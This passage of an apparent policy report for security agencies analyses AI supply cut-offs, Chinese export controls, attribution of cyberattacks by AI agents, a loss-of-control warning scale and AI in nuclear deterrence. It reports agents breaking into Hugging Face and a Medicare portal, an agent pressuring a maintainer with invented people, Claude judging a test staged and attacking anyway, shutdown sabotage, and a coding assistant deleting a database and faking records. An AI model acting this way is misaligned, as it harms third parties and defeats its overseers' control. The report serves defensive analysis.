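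Christakis has the better explanation of the first two weeks, because a government that wanted to favour Americans would probably not have accepted a shutdown that affected them too. The explanation fits the last few days less well, because the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while European defenders were still waiting. Earlier that month, the EU had negotiated an agreement with Anthropic to give ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5.

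A state's motive for cutting off access helps predict the next cut-off, though it makes little difference to a hospital that has lost its model. Security agencies should watch for powerful new models whose safeguards are in dispute if the state's aim was safety, and for disputes over trade or defence if its aim was leverage.

The order also undermined an American programme to sell AI to allies. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios, in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, that the programme's strategy was evidently "no longer relevant" to decision makers. A lobbyist thought the order might be a one-off. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school told Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, that unilateral control may give Washington more leverage for a while but encourages allies to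 become less dependent. The German Marshall Fund judges, in *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, that trust between American and European cyber defenders survived because of years of joint operations.

### What an allied agency could have seen

Public signs suggested that Washington might restrict a model. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for the government to vet frontier models before release. Anthropic was feuding with the administration and treated Mythos 5 as too dangerous for general use. When it launched Fable, it also said that no safeguards were perfect, so someone was almost certain to find a jailbreak.

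Other signs made a cut-off seem less likely. Participation in the vetting was voluntary, and a lawyer who knew the department's earlier advice would have said that the department could not block remote access. In early June, a good analyst might have put the probability of a cut-off within three months at 5% or 10%. That would have justified asking hospitals and power companies to test a replacement, which is inexpensive and useful even if no cut-off happens.

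Nobody could have predicted the date from public sources. The final dispute lasted about a day and reportedly ended with a ninety-minute ultimatum. The NSA had reportedly received Amazon's finding earlier, so an allied service that works closely with the NSA might have heard of it. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards and could have explained what a jailbreak would mean. But an ally can't count on being told. It would do better to agree with Washington in advance that someone will phone a named official as soon as a restriction is under discussion. The German Marshall Fund suggests a transatlantic working group, which could negotiate such a rule.

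### China's draft controls

China gave far more notice. Reuters reported in July that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. The draft restrictions, published on 16 October, would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned or restricted exports.

China's Ministry of Commerce explained the draft in a question-and-answer statement, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and would require export licences for AI technology that helps find software flaws. The ministry fears that hostile groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure, a worry similar to Washington's about Fable. It calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country.

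The draft is almost the reverse of the American order. Foreigners could keep using restricted Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but a company would need a licence to install one on a customer's servers abroad. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source releases would get nearly automatic licences. On 22 October an account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

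Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks China's draft export controls on AI technology show how fragile the US-China trade truce is, and warns that Washington may retaliate. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics points out that export control usually does not mean an export ban (China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026)). For now the draft gives Beijing only weak leverage, because the models that foreigners download most often would still be easy to release. It would be a much stronger sign of pressure if Beijing refused a licence for an open model, or if a leading Chinese laboratory stopped publishing the weights of its best models.

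Beijing can also offer rewards. The ministry promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. A government that joined and came to rely on these easier exports could lose them by leaving.

### American companies that use Chinese models

Some Americans, in turn, fear dependence on Chinese models. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). They compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

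The chairmen's security concerns include that a Chinese model may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded one. They also expect licence terms to get worse, since some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

The companies' own evidence suggests they are less dependent on Chinese AI than the comparison with Huawei implies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, running on servers in the United States, to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could drop most of the others almost at once. Beijing cannot switch off any of these copies. If it withheld new versions, the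 old ones would slowly fall behind, which would matter less for a booking assistant than for software that defends a network. Hidden behaviour in the models is a separate risk that exists even if China never restricts access.

*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They are probably right about the costs, since low prices are a main reason companies choose Chinese models. The chairmen want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models to replace them.

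One proposal is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help any country measure its dependence on foreign AI. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer identified it. Spending figures would not have shown that Airbnb and DoorDash relied on Chinese models, because neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

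### Indicators of pressure and dependence

Licence letters and changes of terms can be early signs of a cut-off. The other indicators in the table help an agency estimate how much harm the cut-off would do.

| Indicator | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Licence letters | Which models and countries an order covers, and any exemptions | Governments may not publish them |
| Changes of terms | New clauses on nationality, location or the right to suspend service | Companies also change terms to make more money |
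| Share of critical services that rely on one foreign model | Use by hospitals, banks and power companies, including models inside other products | Brand names can hide the underlying model |
| Time needed to switch | Days taken in a real drill | Estimates from staff who have never tried it |
| Spending on domestic substitutes | Working computing capacity and models in use | Announced totals, and money that goes to foreign suppliers |

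European spending shows why the last row needs care. Nine days before the June order, the European Commission announced a package targeting about €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software over a decade. It has not confirmed how Europe will pay for the package. Under its proposed rules, only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. The French council says that hosting American services in data centres in France would not prevent a cut-off.

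An American agency should also track the same spending, because allies that start replacing American models in their most sensitive work may have stopped trusting Washington to keep the service running.

### Scoring a country's exposure

An agency can combine the dependence indicators into a rough score for each critical service and add up the results:

exposure = importance × reliance × function lost × days affected

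Importance is the service's share of all critical services, and reliance is the share of the service that uses the foreign model. Function lost is how much worse that part works on whatever fallback is available. The days affected are the length of the cut-off or the time needed to switch, whichever is shorter. The table applies this to an invented country, for a cut-off as long as June's and for one ten times as long.

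| Service | Importance | Reliance | Function lost | Days to switch | Score, 18 days | Score, 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage | 0.4 | 50% | 20% | 60 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Bank fraud checks | 0.3 | 80% | 50% | 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Power companies' network defence | 0.3 | 60% | 50% | 180 | 1.6 | 16.2 |
| Total | | | | | 3.5 | 19.8 |

The short cut-off does as much harm as losing every critical service for 3.5 days. The banks rely on the model most heavily, but they can switch quickly, so the long cut-off hurts them no more than the short one. The power companies account for under half of the harm in the short cut-off and over four fifths in the long one.

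The score also helps compare remedies. If the power companies halve their switching time to 90 days, the total for the long cut-off falls to 11.7, but the total for the short one doesn't change. If they instead find a better fallback that halves the function lost, the total falls to 11.7 for the long cut-off and 2.7 for the short one. The better fallback is therefore the safer investment, unless it costs much more.

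This assumes that the fallback would still be available during the cut-off. If it comes from the same country as the main model, that country's government could restrict both, so the agency should repeat the calculation for the loss of all that country's models. If the power companies would then lose 90% of the function instead of 50%, and nothing else changed, the total for the long cut-off would rise to about 33.

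The score measures how much harm a cut-off could do, but not how likely one is. A cut-off may be less likely if the customer country has leverage of its own. For example, the Netherlands depends on American models, but American chip designers depend on Dutch lithography machines. An agency should keep its detailed results secret, because a hostile government could use them to choose which service to threaten first.

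## Cyberattacks by states and by AI agents acting on their own

After a cyberattack, analysts first have to work out whether a state directed it, a criminal did it for money, or an AI agent went beyond the task someone had given it. There was no such uncertainty about who cut off Anthropic's models in June, because the commerce secretary had signed the order.

A government that blames a rival for a company's accident may retaliate, and the rival will see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. If a government instead dismisses a real operation as an accident, the spies stay in its networks, and other hostile services learn that they can excuse their own operations by claiming that an AI agent escaped.

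American officials faced a simpler version of this problem in February 1998, when intruders got into US military networks while the country was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were a 19-year-old Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum, and two younger American accomplices. BRG's *Nervous System* describes the intrusion as meandering and almost pointless, which would have made it a poor Iraqi attack. That aimlessness was a useful clue that investigators could see before they identified the intruders.

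### Telling the culprits apart

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that AI agents ran from start to finish. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it. It also did not know which model powered the agents, or whether that was a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or an open-weight model on someone's own machines. Knowing that an AI had carried out the attack therefore did not rule out any of the three possible culprits.

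Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI had noticed only well after the victim had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). Schneier (2026) thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company (*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

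The agents stole credentials and moved between internal systems, much as a skilled spy would, so their techniques would not have shown whether a state was behind the intrusion. The data they reached was a better clue, because the only customer content in it was five datasets that seemed to be connected to the test they were taking. A spy inside a company that stores other companies' models would probably have looked for something more valuable.

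The table lists evidence that can help separate the three. These are tendencies, and a careful attacker can imitate some of them.

| Evidence | State | Criminal | Agent beyond its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the intruder took | Plans, secrets, access to use later | Data to sell or hold to ransom | Whatever would complete the task |
| Pace | Pauses while officers make decisions | Pauses, then a demand for payment | Few pauses until the task ends |
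| Equipment | Servers known from earlier operations | Rented tools that many gangs share | Free services found along the way |
| Records at an AI company | An outside account giving orders to attack | The same | An internal job or a customer's ordinary request |
| Afterwards | Denial or silence | A ransom note or a sale | An admission, if the owner has noticed |

In an example with invented numbers, someone breaks into a ministry's statistics server, and an analyst initially puts the chance that the attacker is a state at 40%, a criminal at 50% and an AI agent acting on its own at 10%. The analyst then finds thousands of actions at machine speed in the logs. All agents would leave that pattern, but so would half of state attackers and 40% of criminals, because they use AI too. The chances become 40%, 40% and 20%. The analyst also learns that the intruder copied only health statistics and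 made no attempt to sell them or to keep access to the server. If that happens in 60% of agent cases and 5% of both state and criminal cases, the chance of an agent rises to 75%, and the other two fall to 12.5% each.

A state could make a cyberattack look like the work of an AI agent acting on its own by stealing data with little intelligence value. If it stole only that data, it would not get the secrets it wanted. But it could let investigators detect that theft while hiding its theft of the secrets, so they should keep looking even after they find an explanation that doesn't involve a state.

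The company's own records are the best evidence, if someone checks them. OpenAI and Hugging Face at first gave materially different accounts of how the attack started. Hugging Face later recovered some of the agents' logs and matched them to its own records. A government trying to hide a spying operation could ask a friendly company to claim that an agent had escaped. The victim should therefore withhold some details of the intrusion and check whether the company's logs contain them.

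The AI models that investigators use to analyse an attack can also mislead them. EconoTimes' *Uncontrolled AI Cyberattacks Pose Threat to U.S. Security, Analysts Warn* summarises a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The article notes that METR's experts analysed the Hugging Face records with the same model that had taken part in the hack, and could not rule out that it had deceived them. Using a second, unrelated model would reduce that risk.

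The commentary also describes a case that doesn't fit neatly into any of the table's columns. An intelligence service could train an AI agent for long covert operations and then lose control of it. The state would have started the operation without choosing the target. Its officials might not believe their own agent was responsible, so even an honest denial would be unreliable.

### State use of AI in attacks

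Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* gives more detail about its November 2025 case. The operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points per campaign, while Claude did 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

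Those decision points help investigators, because an attack that waits before each serious step probably has a person in charge. Anthropic was highly confident that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. But it did not publish the technical traces outsiders would need to test that judgement, so an agency should ask for them before repeating it.

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint warning to business leaders. Their statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), predicts that frontier models will transform both attack and defence within months rather than years. It urges leaders to disconnect systems that needn't be online, install security fixes faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access and practise responding to breaches.

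The agency heads admit that none of these measures is new. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, cites experts who are calmer and think established security controls can largely contain the danger. The two sides recommend much the same work and disagree mainly about how long organisations have to do it.

The statement is a useful but vague warning. It names no hostile state and makes no prediction precise enough to check in a year. It also doesn't discuss AI agents that attack without anyone's orders. Three days earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, and nobody in the Australian government knew.

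### Senator Warner's account of Mythos

On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's AI model Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a narrower account, published in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested the model together, and that it had identified some vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours. That did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

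Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that The Economist quoted Warner accurately, but social media users then presented the quotation as a confirmed breach of the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to read Warner's words literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

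The hearing, the article and the posts all rest on Warner's memory of a conversation with Rudd, so an analyst should count them as one source. Warner was arguing for compulsory tests of new models at the time, and a frightening example helped his case. But the official had an incentive to make classified networks sound less vulnerable.

Neither account compares the model with human hackers. According to BRG, an NSA team in a 1997 exercise got into the intelligence directorate of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by phoning, claiming to be from IT and asking for passwords. A successful test break-in is therefore weak evidence of AI's abilities until someone reports how long skilled people needed with the same starting access.

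The two accounts make it likely that Mythos can quickly find flaws in well-defended systems, but they don't justify planning for a foreign service that can enter most classified networks within hours. Officials with clearance could resolve much of the uncertainty by asking how many systems the testers tried, what access they started with, how much human help Mythos had, and which flaws actually led to a break-in.

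### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement* on recent advances in cryptography. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the statement, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

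The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on. The agency's confirmation is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, but outsiders cannot yet tell which messages they put at risk.

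This kind of threat is hard to monitor because someone who copies messages from a cable and decodes them elsewhere, unlike most network intruders, leaves no trace on the victim's machines. Agencies can instead watch how governments handle their own encryption. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the newer standards. A foreign analyst who tracked such notices would have had reason to suspect a discovery. An American analyst should likewise suspect one if Chinese embassies suddenly replace their equipment.

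Two companies made the discovery separately, so others probably can too. If Chinese laboratories are three to eight months behind, an agency might plan for a Chinese discovery between March and August 2027. That estimate is rough because the American companies used unreleased models, while the published lags compare released ones. The danger starts before the discovery, because a hostile service can store encrypted messages now and read them once it finds the weakness. Secrets that must last for years therefore need the newer standards first.

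### Counting vulnerabilities

Public counts of software vulnerabilities also seem to give agencies a measure of the threat. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

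The total is a poor indicator of hostile intent. Defenders use AI to search their own software, so the count would have risen sharply in a peaceful year too, and every flaw that someone finds and fixes leaves one fewer for attackers. But because the share of vulnerabilities that attackers have used held steady at 1.4%, the number used has about doubled, from under 700 out of fewer than 50,000 to about 1,400 out of 100,000.

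Even that number omits how much harm each flaw did and who used it. A better measure compares how long attackers take to start using a published flaw with how long defenders take to install the fix. Suppose attackers typically take 30 days and hospitals take 20, so the hospitals are protected 10 days before attacks begin. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days and the hospitals don't change, they are open to attack for 15 days, even though the total and the exploited share may not have changed. An agency can measure both times for its own country's critical services. It should also count separately the flaws that attackers used before a fix existed, because those suggest a capable attacker who found them first.

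### Agents that went beyond their tasks

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age. OpenAI offered the Australians a briefing and supporting evidence in its September email, but their security staff still needed five days to confirm the flaw. In late September the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, was still investigating, and Hollingworth reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

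On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice to other organisations about the Hugging Face attack. The same danger had already reached the Australian government in the Medicare breach five weeks earlier.

In July, AI agents took unauthorised actions while the UK AI Security Institute was testing what models could do in cyberattacks. The testers had allowed internet access and turned off the companies' misuse filters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that the testers recorded 17 such actions, 15 by an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by one running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The testers found no resulting harm.

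The British institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a replay of the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

A maintainer who received those messages could reasonably have suspected a foreign intelligence service. In 2024 a programmer discovered a back door in a small software project. Whoever hid it had spent more than two years winning the project's trust, helped by accounts that pressed its tired maintainer to share control. Many researchers suspected a state. The length of that operation distinguishes it from the agent's attempt, which fitted within a test. This clue would be less useful if agents ran for months.

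Anthropic found further cases when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in July. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April. In one run, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that a step would be a real attack if it took place on the real internet, then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. Human intruders rarely leave such a direct record of what they thought they were doing. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research showing that models do not always disclose their actual reasoning, so investigators should treat the record as evidence rather than proof.

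Six runs in 141,006 is a rate of about one in 23,500. Ordinary office tasks should go wrong much less often than hacking exercises, but even at a thousandth of that rate, a billion runs would produce about 43 intrusions. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack covered billions of runs.

Outsiders will hear about only some of these incidents. According to Nolan (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026. OpenAI did not disclose the hijacking and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

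Companies could detect some of the danger in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the incidents at Hugging Face, Anthropic and the British institute had three conditions in common: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. An agency can ask each company how many runs a week meet all three conditions, and about attempts that agents abandoned. Earlier OpenAI models had given up when they met the same obstacle as the models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that its agents had worked together to plan the hack in early May, two months before it happened, so anyone reading their logs at the time would have had weeks to act.

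### The loss-of-control framework

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published the framework by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues in February 2026. It lists seven behaviours to watch for:

- Scheming: the system covertly pursues aims its operators did not give it while appearing to comply. In 2025, models that recognised a test behaved better than those that did not.
- Manipulation: it exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight. Researchers found that a model could learn to target the 2% of users who were susceptible and treat everyone else properly.
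- Deception: it creates false beliefs, by lying or by leaving out something important.
- Self-preservation: it resists shutdown, correction or replacement. In one experiment, an OpenAI model sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: it obtains access, data, money or human help beyond its permission.
- Goal misgeneralisation: it competently pursues the wrong aim, because training did not separate that aim from the right one. A game-playing system that always found its coin at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the right, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it.
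- Drift: its good behaviour gradually wears away during use.

The warning levels run from 0 to 5.

| Level | What analysts have seen |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Nothing, in research or in use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in use with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in one system, or more frequent and sophisticated behaviour |
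| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and the harm is large |

The main difficulty with the scale is in assigning the levels.

### Which level fits 2026

In its August analysis, the institute put the Hugging Face, Anthropic and British incidents at Level 2 because they had moved from testing into real systems and all pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. But its findings support a higher grade. It identified two indicators in the Hugging Face case, which meets a condition for Level 3, and three in the British case, which meets a condition for Level 4.

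| Incident | Indicators | Highest level with a condition met | Argument for a lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation | 3 | It began in a test with filters off |
| UK AI Security Institute | Resource acquisition, deception, manipulation | 4 | Also a test, with no known harm |
| Medicare | Resource acquisition | 2 | None needed |
| Gym booking | Goal misgeneralisation | 4, if any harm counts | The harm was trivial |

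In the last row, an ordinary user's AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). This is measurable harm, which Level 4 mentions, but it is too minor to justify a severe warning, so the scale needs a minimum amount of harm.

It is also unclear how many conditions a case must meet. The Level 4 entry lists several, separated by semicolons, with no indication of whether one is enough. If one is, the world had reached Level 4 before the scale was published. One of the paper's examples is a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, created over 4,000 fake user records to cover this up, and falsely claimed that the data couldn't be restored. The paper finds deception, self-preservation and scheming in that case. If a case must meet every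 condition, none of the 2026 incidents in the table qualifies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level.

Level 3 is the most defensible grade for the end of 2026. The argument for Level 2 treats the incidents as laboratory accidents, but those involving the Medicare research task and the gym assistant were not. The incidents also show a consistent pattern across deployments. Agents from two leading companies entered other people's systems while pursuing narrow tasks, and the Center for a New American Security cites reports of agents escaping control at Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Level 5 does not fit because people regained control in every well-documented case.

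Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. An agency that adopts the scale should assign an action to each level, such as daily contact with the laboratories at Level 3, so that choosing a level leads to a response.

### What the scale leaves out

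The levels measure how far AI systems have escaped their operators' control, not how dangerous an incident is between states. If a military AI agent cut off a neighbouring country's electricity exactly as ordered, it would show none of the seven indicators, and the scale could stay at 0. But a minor loss of control could start a crisis. The Medicare breach would have had the same level even if the agent had belonged to a Chinese laboratory and China had been in a naval standoff with Australia.

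An agency could add a separate rating for diplomatic danger, based on questions like these:

- What did the agent enter? A statistics portal is much less alarming than a network that warns of missile attacks.
- How tense are relations between the owner's country and the victim's?
- How soon could the owner prove that it was an accident? OpenAI took 54 days to document the Medicare breach, and a crisis might not last that long.
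- Who has the data now? A government could order the company to hand over whatever its agent took, which would turn an accident into espionage after the event.

The Medicare breach would score low on this rating because the two countries are allies and, as far as OpenAI could tell, the agent did not reach patient records. If the agent's owner were Chinese and the breach happened during a naval standoff, it would score high on at least two of the four questions. Australian officials would then need to ask the company to hand over its logs and delete the data within hours. They would do this through a contact agreed on beforehand, similar to the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing have announced.

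## Military and nuclear decisions

In a nuclear crisis, a government might not have the hours it would need to find out whether an AI agent had acted on its own. A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive in half that time. Deterrence has survived such short warnings because the large nuclear powers keep some weapons where an enemy can't easily find them, mostly on submarines and mobile launchers. These weapons give them a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A surprise attack would therefore be suicidal, and the victim would not have to fire back within minutes.

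AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by giving leaders less time to decide, revealing where nuclear weapons are hidden, or making a government believe it must act before a rival's lead in AI becomes permanent.

### Less time to decide

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think, so governments might hand launch decisions to machines. They cite the "dead hand", a system the Soviet Union built so that its missiles could still launch if an attack killed its leaders. (By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch.) Automation might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground, and an adversary might be able to manipulate the software.

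The main technical objection is that AI doesn't make missiles fly faster and could even give leaders more time. Suppose a missile lands 30 minutes after launch, and staff need 12 minutes to confirm the attack, 5 to brief the president and 5 to pass on an order. The president then has 8 minutes to decide, or 18 if software confirms the attack in 2. This is a good argument for faster analysis, but the extra time helps little if the software is wrong and the armed forces have dropped the slower check that would have caught the mistake.

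An agency can learn most about a rival's reliance on AI in military and nuclear decisions from the rival's exercises. It can record how many people have to agree before a launch, how long each has to decide, and whether crews still practise with the software switched off. A fall in the number of people or the time they have would be a worse sign than a purchase of faster computers.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

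Second-strike capability depends on keeping nuclear weapons hidden. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI could create a "transparent ocean" in which nuclear submarines can no longer hide. AI might also pinpoint mobile launchers on land, or make missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. It would most likely find submarines and launchers by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and drones that human analysts could never search in time.

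But software can find only what the sensors pick up. Seawater blocks radar and most light, and a modern submarine can be quieter than the sea around it. The side being tracked can also adapt, for instance by using decoys or false signals. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such tracking and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

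An attacker would also have to destroy nearly everything at once. Suppose a country has four submarines at sea and its enemy has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the outcomes are independent, the enemy has a 66% chance of sinking all four, so about a third of the time at least one survives with enough warheads to destroy several cities. With 100 mobile launchers and a 95% chance against each, an average of five would survive. But the outcomes may not be independent. If an AI system discovers a weakness that all the submarines share, such as a pattern in how they communicate, the attacker might find all four.

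A country can test the danger to its own submarines by giving analysts and the best available models the data that a rival could collect, and asking them to find the submarines. Its agencies can look abroad for new underwater sensors, radar satellites and long-range sea drones. They can also look for signs that a rival fears being tracked, such as keeping more submarines at sea, moving its launchers more often or adopting a policy of firing as soon as it detects an attack. The last would be the most dangerous, because it makes a false alarm far more likely to start a war.

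### Fear of a permanent lead

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI systems doing all the research on their own successors. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. A government that expected a rival to reach this point soon might think it had to attack now or accept the rival's terms indefinitely. As a loose precedent, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

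The strongest objection is that a lead in software takes time to become a lead in weapons. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, and others think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Meanwhile, the rival's existing missiles would still work. This objection is persuasive for a lead of a few months, but less so if the leader's first move is a cyberattack, which requires no manufacturing.

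Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. An agency therefore needs to know what a rival's leaders believe as well as what the technology can do. It could look for articles in military journals about attacking data centres, or for new orders telling spies to find out a laboratory's training schedule. It should also consider how its own leaders sound abroad. President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which a Chinese analyst could quote as evidence of a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so such remarks could still affect whether it decides to race.

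### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn this fear into a form of deterrence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. States will therefore spy on one another's AI projects. If a state detects a bid for dominance, it will threaten to sabotage the project, and will do so if necessary. The rival, expecting to lose its investment, will hold back or accept inspections. They think this already describes the situation between AI superpowers. The table adapts their escalation ladder. The last column is an inference about how each step would look to the target.

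| Step | Example | What the target would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading staff messages through a flaw in their phones | Probably nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a training run, or making chips fail more often | A disappointing model |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling the cooling or a nearby power plant | An attack, perhaps by an unknown attacker |
| Physical attack | A missile strike on the data centre | An act of war |
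| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, or threats to other assets | The start of a general war |

The weakest point of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the trigger. A state would strike first because of a forecast about what a project might become, whereas under nuclear deterrence it retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. The most concrete trigger would be fully automated AI research, which is hard to recognise even from inside a company. METR's evaluators saw Anthropic's internal data and still could not say precisely how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, and might not know about a hidden project at all.

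Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on spies alone. They suggest that AI inspectors might eventually examine a site's code and report only whether it was building a forbidden model, though they admit this is speculative. Inspections would help at declared sites, but a government would first have to make its threat believable, using whatever its spies had found.

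The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, and sabotage could also damage a data centre by disrupting its power or cooling. A state could bury its data centre, but by one estimate construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else the state values.

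Sabotage by hacking might delay an AI developer only briefly. Going by Anthropic's figures, a site with 100,000 chips could train most of the Claude models released in 2026 in under a month each. If a hacker secretly ruined such a run, the developer would lose a month at most, or a few days if it saved a copy every day and noticed the damage quickly. Bombing the site would cause a much longer delay, unless the developer could rent chips elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues expected AI development to need less computing or centralisation only in the far future, but Anthropic's figures suggest that this change may already have begun.

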